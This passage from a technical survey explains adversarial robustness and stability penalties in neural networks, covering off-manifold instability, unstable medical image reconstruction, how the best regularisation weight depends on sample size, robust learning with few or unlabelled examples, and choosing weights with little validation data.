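*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that existence and learnability can come apart completely. For any training set size, there is a family of two-class tasks for which all of the following hold:

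- every task in the family has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy;
- one learning algorithm finds a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy on every task;
- every learning algorithm has a robust accuracy below 51%, averaged over the tasks and training sets.

For example, suppose that each input has a small coordinate, +0.01 or −0.01, whose sign gives the label. The rest of the input is at one of many widely spaced positions, and a coin toss decides the class of each position. A classifier that maps every position to its class is fully robust. A learner can instead get every label right from the small coordinate, but a perturbation of 0.01 can erase that coordinate. The learner's accuracy at positions outside the training set is then no better than chance on average. If there are 100 times as many positions as training examples, its robust accuracy averages at most 50.5%.

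The theorem shows that training may be unable to find a robust classifier even when one exists. It does not show that photographs behave like these tasks, which were constructed for the proof. Real classes have regularities that a coin toss lacks, and adversarial training reaches substantial robust accuracy on test images. It is still unsettled how much of the remaining loss of accuracy comes from the data and how much from the training methods.

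### Directions along and off the data manifold

The accuracy lost to stability also depends on the direction in which the network has to be stable. Along the data manifold, the target may change, and the regression bound applies. There are no data off the manifold, so a network can be flat in those directions without changing its output on any real input.

He, Tsai and Ward (2022), in *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space*, show that ordinary training does not make use of this freedom. They study data that lie in a flat subspace. Write each input as (u, v), where u gives its position in the subspace and v its displacement from it, so v = 0 for every training example. A linear model has the output

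f(u, v) = a · u + b · v.

Since v is always zero, b has no effect on the training loss, so its gradient is zero. Gradient descent adjusts a and leaves b at its random starting value. Setting b to zero would make the model perfectly stable off the subspace without changing its accuracy on the data, but training does not do this.

In a ReLU network, the first-layer weights that multiply v stay at their starting values for the same reason, and later layers can amplify their effect. He and colleagues illustrate this with an MNIST classifier that has 98.14% test accuracy. They took the direction in which the training images vary least and changed the component of the first-layer weights along it. The output on the test image they show changed only when they also moved the image in that direction, and the predicted digit could change too.

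They suggest that this may explain adversarial examples that are close to real images but off the manifold. This is plausible, but their theorems give only an upper limit on how much the output can vary off the subspace, which does not prove that a trained network is unstable there. The manifold of photographs is also unlikely to be flat.

Both of the general remedies studied have a drawback. Weight decay, the usual penalty on squared weights, shrinks the unused weights towards zero, but it also shrinks the weights that fit the data. In an experiment with three data coordinates and two unused ones, more weight decay made the network more stable off the subspace but raised both training and test loss.

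The other remedy is to add noise to the training inputs while keeping their labels. Noise off the subspace trains the network to ignore v, and if the subspace is flat, this noise does not conflict with any label. Noise along the subspace moves an input to a point where the correct target may differ. For example, suppose the target is sin(πu) and the noise in u has a standard deviation of σ. The best prediction at a noisy input is an average of the targets around it, which is the true curve multiplied by exp(−π²σ²/2). With σ = 0.1 the curve loses 5% of its height, and with σ = 0.3 it loses 36%.

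He et al. therefore recommend fitting the noise to the shape of the manifold when it is known. On a curved manifold, even noise that points directly away from the surface has to be limited, because a large displacement can move an input close to another part of the surface, where the target is different.

The penalties described earlier do not make this distinction. The original manifold penalty leaves out slopes off the manifold, which are the ones to reduce if the network is to become more stable with little loss of accuracy. The corner-pair and Jacobian penalties weight all directions equally. For example, if the manifold is the horizontal axis and a network computes 3h + 100v, the sum of its squared slopes is 9 + 10,000. Training can remove the 10,000 without affecting accuracy, but any further reduction has to come from the slope of 3, which the targets may require. This may be one reason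 why the first small increases in a penalty weight often reduce accuracy only slightly, while later increases reduce it more.

### Image reconstruction

In medical imaging, a scanner often records fewer measurements than the image has pixels, and a reconstruction method has to estimate the image from those measurements. Because the output is the image, a network cannot shrink its outputs to reduce its stability constant, and the regression bound applies in full.

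Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020) explain in *The troublesome kernel* why neural networks for this task are often unstable. Let A be the matrix that turns an image x into its measurements Ax. The kernel of A is the set of changes to the image that leave the measurements the same. If two images differ by something in the kernel, no method can tell them apart. If they differ by something close to the kernel, their measurements differ only slightly, and a method that recovers both images accurately has to turn that slight difference into a large one.

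For example, suppose an image has two pixels, and the scanner records the first in full and only 1% of the second. The images (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 1 apart, but their measurements, (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), are only 0.01 apart. A network that recovers both images to within 0.1 must produce outputs at least 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 apart, so its stability constant must be at least 0.8/0.01 = 80.

*The troublesome kernel* compares neural networks with sparse regularisation, an older approach that assumes natural images can be described simply in a fixed form, such as a sum of a few wavelets. Under suitable conditions, sparse regularisation has proven guarantees of accuracy and stability. The paper finds that a network can achieve lower errors in some cases, but only by being unstable, and that the instability increases with the improvement. For some problems, both approaches are optimal at first, but adding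 two training examples makes the network unstable. The new examples can be arbitrarily close to existing ones.

Even without a carefully designed attack, random noise has some chance of triggering the instability, because the harmful perturbations fill whole regions. In one demonstration, researchers drew 100 random noise patterns and chose the one that did the most damage to a network for magnetic resonance imaging. The network added a dark area that was not in the original image. A false detail like this could lead to a wrong diagnosis.

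A penalty can limit the constant, but its weight is difficult to choose because the best value depends on the training images. In the two-pixel example, suppose that the method estimates the second pixel by multiplying its measurement by c, which is then the stability constant for that pixel. Training minimises

s · (0.01c − 1)² + γc²,

where s is the average squared value of the pixel in the training images and γ is the penalty weight. The best choice is c = 0.01s / (0.0001s + γ). With γ = 0.00001 and a pixel value of 1 in every training image, c is about 91, and the method recovers 91% of the detail. If only one training image in a hundred contains the detail, the same weight gives c ≈ 9, and the method recovers only 9%. Getting back to 91% would require a weight 100 times smaller. But with c = 91, measurement noise of 0.01 produces a false detail almost as strong as a real one.

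In this example, the best weight changes smoothly with the data, but *The troublesome kernel* shows that it can depend on the data much more abruptly. For some problems, a suitable weight gives the best possible reconstruction method, but no weight does after one training example is added or replaced. For other problems, the same weight continues to work no matter how many examples are added.

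## What changes when training data are few

The best penalty weight also depends on the number of training examples. With few examples, a fitted function follows both the underlying pattern and the noise in the data. A stability penalty reduces the error from noise, but it also makes the function flatter than the true one. More data shrink the error from noise but not the error from flattening, so a weight that lowers the total error with ten examples can raise it with a thousand.

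### Fitting one slope

Suppose that y = βx + noise, where the true slope β is 1 and the noise has variance 1. There are n examples, with inputs scaled so that Σxᵢ² = n. The model is f(x) = wx, so its stability constant is |w|, and training minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − wxᵢ)² + γw².

The solution is w = (1 + e)/(1 + γ), where e is the average over the examples of xᵢ times the noise in yᵢ. This average has mean 0 and variance 1/n. The error in the slope is (e − γ)/(1 + γ), and its expected square is

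(γ² + 1/n)/(1 + γ)² = (n²γ² + n)/(n + nγ)².

In the numerator on the left, 1/n comes from the noise and γ² from the flattening.

| Examples | γ = 0 | γ = 0.1 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.091 | 0.275 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.250 |

The best penalty weight is 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, and any weight below 2/(n − 1) gives a lower error than no penalty. This limit is 0.22 for ten examples and 0.002 for a thousand. Keeping the weight at 0.1 with a thousand examples therefore makes the error nine times larger than with no penalty, so the weight has to be retuned when the sample size changes.

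The 1/n rule applies when the fitting loss is the average of the squared errors. If the loss is their sum instead, the best weight in this example is 1 for every n. Papers differ in this convention, so their weights are not directly comparable.

The best weight lowers the error by only 9% at n = 10, but the gain is larger when the true slope is small compared with the noise. With β = 0.3 and the same n, the best weight is about 1.1 and cuts the error from 0.100 to 0.047. Penalties can help image classifiers considerably when data are scarce, perhaps partly because most of an image's thousands of pixel values are only weakly related to the label.

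### Experiments that vary the number of examples

The main experiments of this kind date from 2015 to 2018 and used networks that are small by current standards. The results below are for clean inputs only.

In *Manifold Regularized Discriminative Neural Networks*, Zhai and Zhang (2015) penalised the squared difference between a network's outputs for an image and for a copy with added Gaussian noise. They trained a network with three hidden layers on MNIST, using labels for only some of the 50,000 training images. The table gives error rates on the test set.

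| Labels | No penalty | Penalty, with unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32.61% | 26.04% |
| 600 | 13.14% | 5.16% |
| 1,000 | 11.15% | 3.03% |
| 3,000 | 6.91% | 1.88% |

Only the penalised network used the unlabelled images, so the table does not isolate the effect of the penalty. The penalised network made 73% fewer errors with 3,000 labels but only 20% fewer with 100, so the benefit did not grow as labels became scarcer. This is probably because the penalty, like Jin and Rinard's, does not spread labels from one image to another. A generative model, which learns how the images vary, had an error rate of 3.33% with 100 labels.

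On CIFAR-10, Zhai and Zhang separated the effect of the penalty from the effect of extra unlabelled images, but they used all the labels. Applying the penalty to the labelled images alone lowered the test error, and adding unlabelled images from CIFAR-100, which has different classes, lowered it further.

*Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (2016) compares the Jacobian penalty with weight decay on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The Jacobian penalty gave higher accuracy in every comparison of fully connected networks. On MNIST, a four-layer network trained with it on 20,000 images was as accurate as one trained with weight decay on considerably more. Each result is an average over five random draws of the training set.

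In *LDMNet*, Zhu, Qiu and colleagues tested a penalty closer to the original manifold regularisation. They join each input to its features, the values at the network's last hidden layer, to make a single list. If the features vary smoothly with the input, these lists should lie on a surface of low dimension, so the method penalises that dimension.

Zhu and colleagues compute the dimension of the surface formed by the inputs and features. They use a theorem that a surface's dimension equals the sum of the squared slopes of all the coordinates along it. For example, a line in the direction (0.6, 0.8) has coordinate slopes of 0.6 and 0.8, and 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, the dimension of a line. Training cannot change the inputs, so it can only reduce the part of the sum that comes from the features. That part is a manifold penalty on the features, which they compute with a graph Laplacian.

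Each pair in the table gives the accuracy of the better of weight decay and dropout, then that of LDMNet. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Images per class | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92.31% → 95.57% | 71.94% → 74.64% | 35.94% → 41.55% |
| 100 | 94.05% → 96.73% | 79.94% → 81.36% | 43.18% → 48.73% |
| 400 | 97.95% → 98.41% | 87.38% → 88.03% | 56.79% → 60.08% |
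| 700 | 98.07% → 98.61% | 89.83% → 90.07% | 62.59% → 65.59% |
| 6,000 | 99.41% → 99.39% | | |

The gain shrinks on all three datasets as the number of images grows, and on MNIST it disappears. The sizes of the gains are less certain, because Zhu and colleagues chose the settings that gave each method its best performance and mention a validation set only for a separate experiment on faces. If they used the test images to choose, the accuracies are somewhat too high, perhaps more so for LDMNet, which had more settings to choose from than the other methods.

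The face experiment is a stronger case for the penalty. The task was to match near-infrared photographs of people to ordinary ones, with about 6,300 infrared and 2,500 ordinary images for training. Features from an existing face-recognition network gave 74.51% accuracy. Training two further layers on these features with dropout lowered accuracy to 66.97%, because the new layers overfitted. Training the same two layers with LDMNet raised accuracy from 74.51% to 85.02%.

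LDMNet works with so few images even though sparse data made the graph penalty nearly useless in Jin and Rinard's analysis. It scales each image's kernel to the distance to its tenth-nearest neighbour, so edges keep a substantial weight however far apart the images are. It can also restrict the neighbours to images of the same class. The long edges draw the features of similar images together, which can improve accuracy without making the network locally stable.

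The regularisation weights that Zhu and colleagues chose on MNIST follow the 1/n rule well. As the training set grew from 500 to 60,000 images, the weight for weight decay fell from 0.1 to 0.001, and its product with the number of images stayed between 30 and 60. For LDMNet's penalty, the product stayed between 25 and 70. The rule did not hold on CIFAR-10, where LDMNet's weight was 0.01 at every size from 500 to 7,000 images. The rule is therefore a reasonable way to choose a starting value, which still needs tuning.

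Comparisons between datasets are weaker evidence than these experiments. In Khan and colleagues' study, a stability penalty reduced accuracy most on Imagenette, the smallest dataset, but Imagenette's larger images and unfinished training could also explain the loss.

### Borrowing from a larger dataset

If a larger dataset has already given a rough estimate w₀ of the slope, the penalty can be γ(w − w₀)², which pulls the slope towards w₀ rather than towards zero. With w₀ = 0.9, γ = 1 and ten examples, the expected squared error is (0.01 + 0.1)/4 ≈ 0.028, compared with 0.275 for a penalty of the same weight that pulls towards zero.

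*SMART* (2019) applies a similar idea to language models, which usually learn from a very large body of text before being fine-tuned on a small dataset. One part of the method is a worst-neighbour penalty. Because words are discrete, the search for the worst neighbour perturbs the lists of numbers that represent them inside the network. The other part, Bregman proximal point optimisation, penalises updates that change the network's outputs too much from the previous iteration, which helps the network keep what it learned before fine-tuning.

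*SMART* reports better results on several language benchmarks, including GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks whose training sets vary widely in size. These gains come from both parts of the method together, and an average over GLUE does not show how much the smallest tasks benefit.

In medical imaging and materials science, large training sets are often unavailable because of patient privacy or because taking a measurement destroys the sample. Neumayer and Altekrüger (2025), in *Stability of Data-Dependent Ridge-Regularization for Inverse Problems*, reconstruct an image x from measurements y by minimising

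D(Hx, y) + λR(x).

H describes how the scanner turns an image into measurements, D measures the mismatch with the actual measurements, and R penalises images that look implausible. The method learns R from ordinary photographs and uses the small specialist dataset only to fine-tune how strongly R applies in each part of the image. This leaves much less to learn from the scarce data than training a whole network would. The reported reconstructions are of high quality in simulations of computed tomography and of material microstructures. Because R acts on the reconstructed image rather than on changes in a network's output, these results are only indirect evidence about stability penalties.

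### Small regression networks

Scientific and engineering datasets often have a few hundred or a few thousand rows, and a network with one hidden layer may be enough for them. Pallage and Lesage-Landry (2024), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Shallow Convex Neural Networks*, train such networks to do well on the worst data distribution within a chosen distance of the training data. In their formulation, this is the same as minimising the average absolute error plus a penalty equal to that distance times a norm of the weights.

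They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected error on new data exceeds the training error by at most

2BR/√N + BR · √(8 ln(2/δ)/N),

where B bounds the norm of the weights, R bounds the size of the examples and N is their number. With BR = 1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 7.4/√N, or 0.74 for 100 examples and 0.074 for 10,000. Halving B saves 0.37 in the small sample but only 0.037 in the large one, so smaller weights have much more to offer when data are few. The guarantee itself is weak for small samples, since no error can exceed 1 in this case.

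Pallage and Lesage-Landry varied the penalty weight and the number of hidden units on two public datasets, on the energy efficiency of buildings (768 examples) and the strength of concrete (1,030 examples). For each network, they computed the largest change in output that a small perturbation of any input could cause. More regularisation made the networks more stable, but the lowest test errors came with little regularisation and many hidden units. On the energy data, an intermediate weight gave the best compromise between low error and high stability, though not the lowest error.

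A small dataset does not always need a large penalty. The energy data had few examples, yet little regularisation was best. These data come from building simulations, which have little noise, and in the slope example the best weight is proportional to the variance of the noise.

They also tested their method on hourly electricity use in 16 buildings in Montréal, training on 12 weeks of readings (2,016 examples) to predict the next week. It had a lower mean absolute error than a Gaussian process on 10 of the 16 buildings. A fair coin would land heads at least 10 times in 16 tosses 23% of the time, so this is weak evidence of an advantage.

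Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026), in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, penalise a proved upper bound on the stability constant directly. Their loss is half the sum of squared errors plus a weight times the square of the bound. Ordinary training may settle at a poor solution of this problem, so they improve an already trained network as follows:

1. Record which hidden units are on at each training example.
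2. Hold those states and the output weights fixed. The problem of choosing the remaining weights is then convex, so a solver can find its global optimum.
3. Recompute the bound and repeat.

No step of the procedure can increase the loss. On the servo dataset, its loss was on average 5.9% lower than that of an earlier method for the same problem, and on the machine dataset it was 7.5% lower. The standard versions of these datasets have only 167 and 209 examples.

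A lower training loss does not guarantee a lower error on new data, especially with 100 hidden units and so few examples, so the test results are more informative. Yin and Lesage-Landry measured squared error on clean inputs and under PGD attacks of two sizes. For eight combinations of dataset and starting network, including all three starting networks on the machine dataset, their method alone had the lowest median error on clean inputs and under both attacks. A stability penalty can therefore improve both accuracy and robustness on some small datasets, as one would expect when noise is the main source of error. They did not vary the number of examples, so it is unclear whether the gain in accuracy would persist with more data.

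### Robustness can need more examples than accuracy

A penalty can help a network learn more from a small sample, but the sample may still contain too little information to train a robust classifier. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning, even for a simple kind of data. The result holds for every training algorithm and every family of models.

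For example, suppose that an input has 10,000 values, each with a standard deviation of 10. The mean of each value is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, but which class has the positive mean varies from value to value. An attack can shift every value by 0.5. A classifier that knew all the signs would be almost perfect even under attack. A learner can estimate them by multiplying each training example by its label (+1 or −1) and averaging, then use the averages as weights. Its approximate accuracy is:

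| Training examples | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 16% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 99.8% |

When the weights are estimated from only ten examples, each one is very noisy. On a clean input, the errors in 10,000 weights mostly cancel. An attacker chooses the direction of each shift to match the sign of the learned weight, so the errors add up instead. A good estimate of the weights' combined effect is enough for accuracy, but robustness requires good estimates of the individual weights.

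A lack of data can also make robust training less accurate on clean inputs. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) studies a regression problem where the true function is a staircase. A simplified version has a flat step around each whole number, with height equal to that number. If the training set contains only 0, 1 and 2, a smooth fit without a robustness requirement is a straight line, which is also right at 3, 4 and beyond. A robust fit must be flat around each training point. Its smoothest continuation beyond 2 is a flat line, so it predicts 2 at every later step. With examples on every step, the robust fit would be right everywhere. In the paper's experiments, the gap in clean error between robust and ordinary training shrank as the training set grew.

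*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof by Chen and colleagues that extra data can widen the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and robust classifiers. This can happen in the earlier task with one strong feature and 900 weak ones. If a learner estimates the weak features' weights by averaging ten examples, those features together predict the label correctly only about 82% of the time, so the strong feature, at 95%, is the better predictor. With 1,000 examples, the weak features alone reach 99.8%. Only the ordinary classifier can use this improvement, because an attack reverses the weak features, so the gap grows from almost nothing to about 5 points.

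### Using unlabelled inputs

Unlabelled inputs are often much cheaper than labelled ones. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split the robust error into an accuracy part and a stability part, much as Zhang and colleagues do. They use unlabelled inputs to lower the stability part, and show in theory that, with enough of them, robust learning can need almost as few labels as ordinary learning. This agrees with Schmidt and colleagues' result, because the total number of inputs is still large.

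*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports that adding unlabelled images to 4,000 labelled ones raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 21.7%. This was more than 95% of the gain from adding the same images with their labels. The paper also reports a 4% improvement over the best previous result from adding images from a large, uncurated collection. These measurements predate AutoAttack, so the absolute accuracies may be too high.

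Robust self-training, the method in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), gives the unlabelled inputs provisional labels:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled examples.
2. Use its predictions to label the other inputs.
3. Train a robust classifier on both sets.

In the staircase example, the straight line through 0, 1 and 2 gives the correct heights at 3, 4 and beyond. With these heights as added targets, the robust fit no longer flattens out after 2.

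*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proves that self-training removes the conflict between clean and robust error in linear regression. The provisional labels keep the robust model close to the ordinary one where inputs are common but let it differ in directions in which the data hardly vary, so it can become more stable without losing accuracy on real inputs. In the paper's experiments, self-training lowered both clean and robust error compared with robust training on the labelled data alone.

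Self-training depends on the accuracy of the first classifier. If it mislabels 10% of the unlabelled inputs, the last step trains the network to give those inputs a stable wrong answer. With only a few dozen labels, the error rate could be much higher. Self-training is therefore most useful when there are enough labels for ordinary accuracy but too few for robustness, as in the ten examples in the table above.

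### Choosing the weight with little validation data

When training data are few, validation data usually are too, which makes the choice of weight unreliable. In the slope example with ten training examples, the best weight lowers the expected error from 0.100 to 0.091. A comparison of the two fits on ten validation examples has a standard error of about 0.06, more than six times the gain. Reducing the standard error to half the gain would take about 1,600 validation examples. Adding those examples to the training set instead would cut the error to about 0.0006 with no regularisation penalty.

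The same problem affects classifiers. Suppose that networks trained with two different regularisation weights have true accuracies of 82% and 80%, and that exactly one of them is right on 10% of inputs. The less accurate network scores higher on about a quarter of validation sets of 100 images, and on about 2% of sets of 1,000.

When the regularisation weight is chosen by validation accuracy, trying more weights makes the chosen network's validation accuracy overstate its true accuracy by more. Suppose ten weights give equally accurate networks and, for each pair of networks, exactly one is correct on 10% of inputs. The highest accuracy on 100 validation images will then be about 3.4 percentage points above the true accuracy on average.

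Published experiments often avoid this difficulty by assuming far more validation data than a user would have. Zhai and Zhang chose their penalty weights using 10,000 labelled images, even for the network with only 100 training labels. In their results, a network trained on 3,000 labels without the penalty has an error rate of 6.91%, compared with 26.04% for one trained on 100 labels with the penalty. A user who had those 10,000 validation labels would therefore do better to train on most of them.

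Validation data can also be unrepresentative. Pallage and Lesage-Landry trained several kinds of model on synthetic data with many outliers. When only the training set contained outliers, linear models did badly compared with most of the nonlinear ones. When the validation set contained outliers too, linear models became competitive at the higher level of corruption. Pallage and Lesage-Landry suggest that clean validation data had helped the nonlinear models to adjust, while corrupted validation data can lead to settings that fit the outliers.

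Khan and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation. Cross-validation makes better use of a small dataset because every example is used for validation in turn. Repeated cross-validation averages the results over several random divisions of the data, which reduces the influence of a lucky division or a lucky starting point for training.

Repeating the random division of the data adds no information about inputs outside the sample. Suppose the standard error of an accuracy estimate is 4 points because there are only 100 examples, and the random division adds independent noise of 2 points. The combined standard error is about 4.5 points. Averaging over ten divisions lowers it only to about 4.05, and no number of divisions can bring it below 4.

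Cross-validation also tends to choose a weight that is slightly too large, because each network trains on only part of the data. If the best weight is proportional to 1/n, five-fold cross-validation finds the best weight for 0.8n examples, which is 25% too large for the full set. Multiplying the chosen weight by 0.8 corrects this. With ten folds, the excess is 11%.

Nested cross-validation can measure the accuracy of the whole procedure, including the choice of regularisation weight. An inner cross-validation chooses the weight, and an outer one tests the result on examples that the inner one never used. This removes the bias from selecting the best-scoring weight, but it requires many training runs. Six candidate weights, five inner folds and five outer folds require 150 runs, before any repeats or final fits. Choosing the weight for robustness also requires attacking each network.

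The folds must also be independent. All scans from one patient have to go into the same fold, because otherwise the network can score well by recognising the patient. If the whole sample comes from one hospital, cross-validation doesn't measure how well the chosen weight will work at another.
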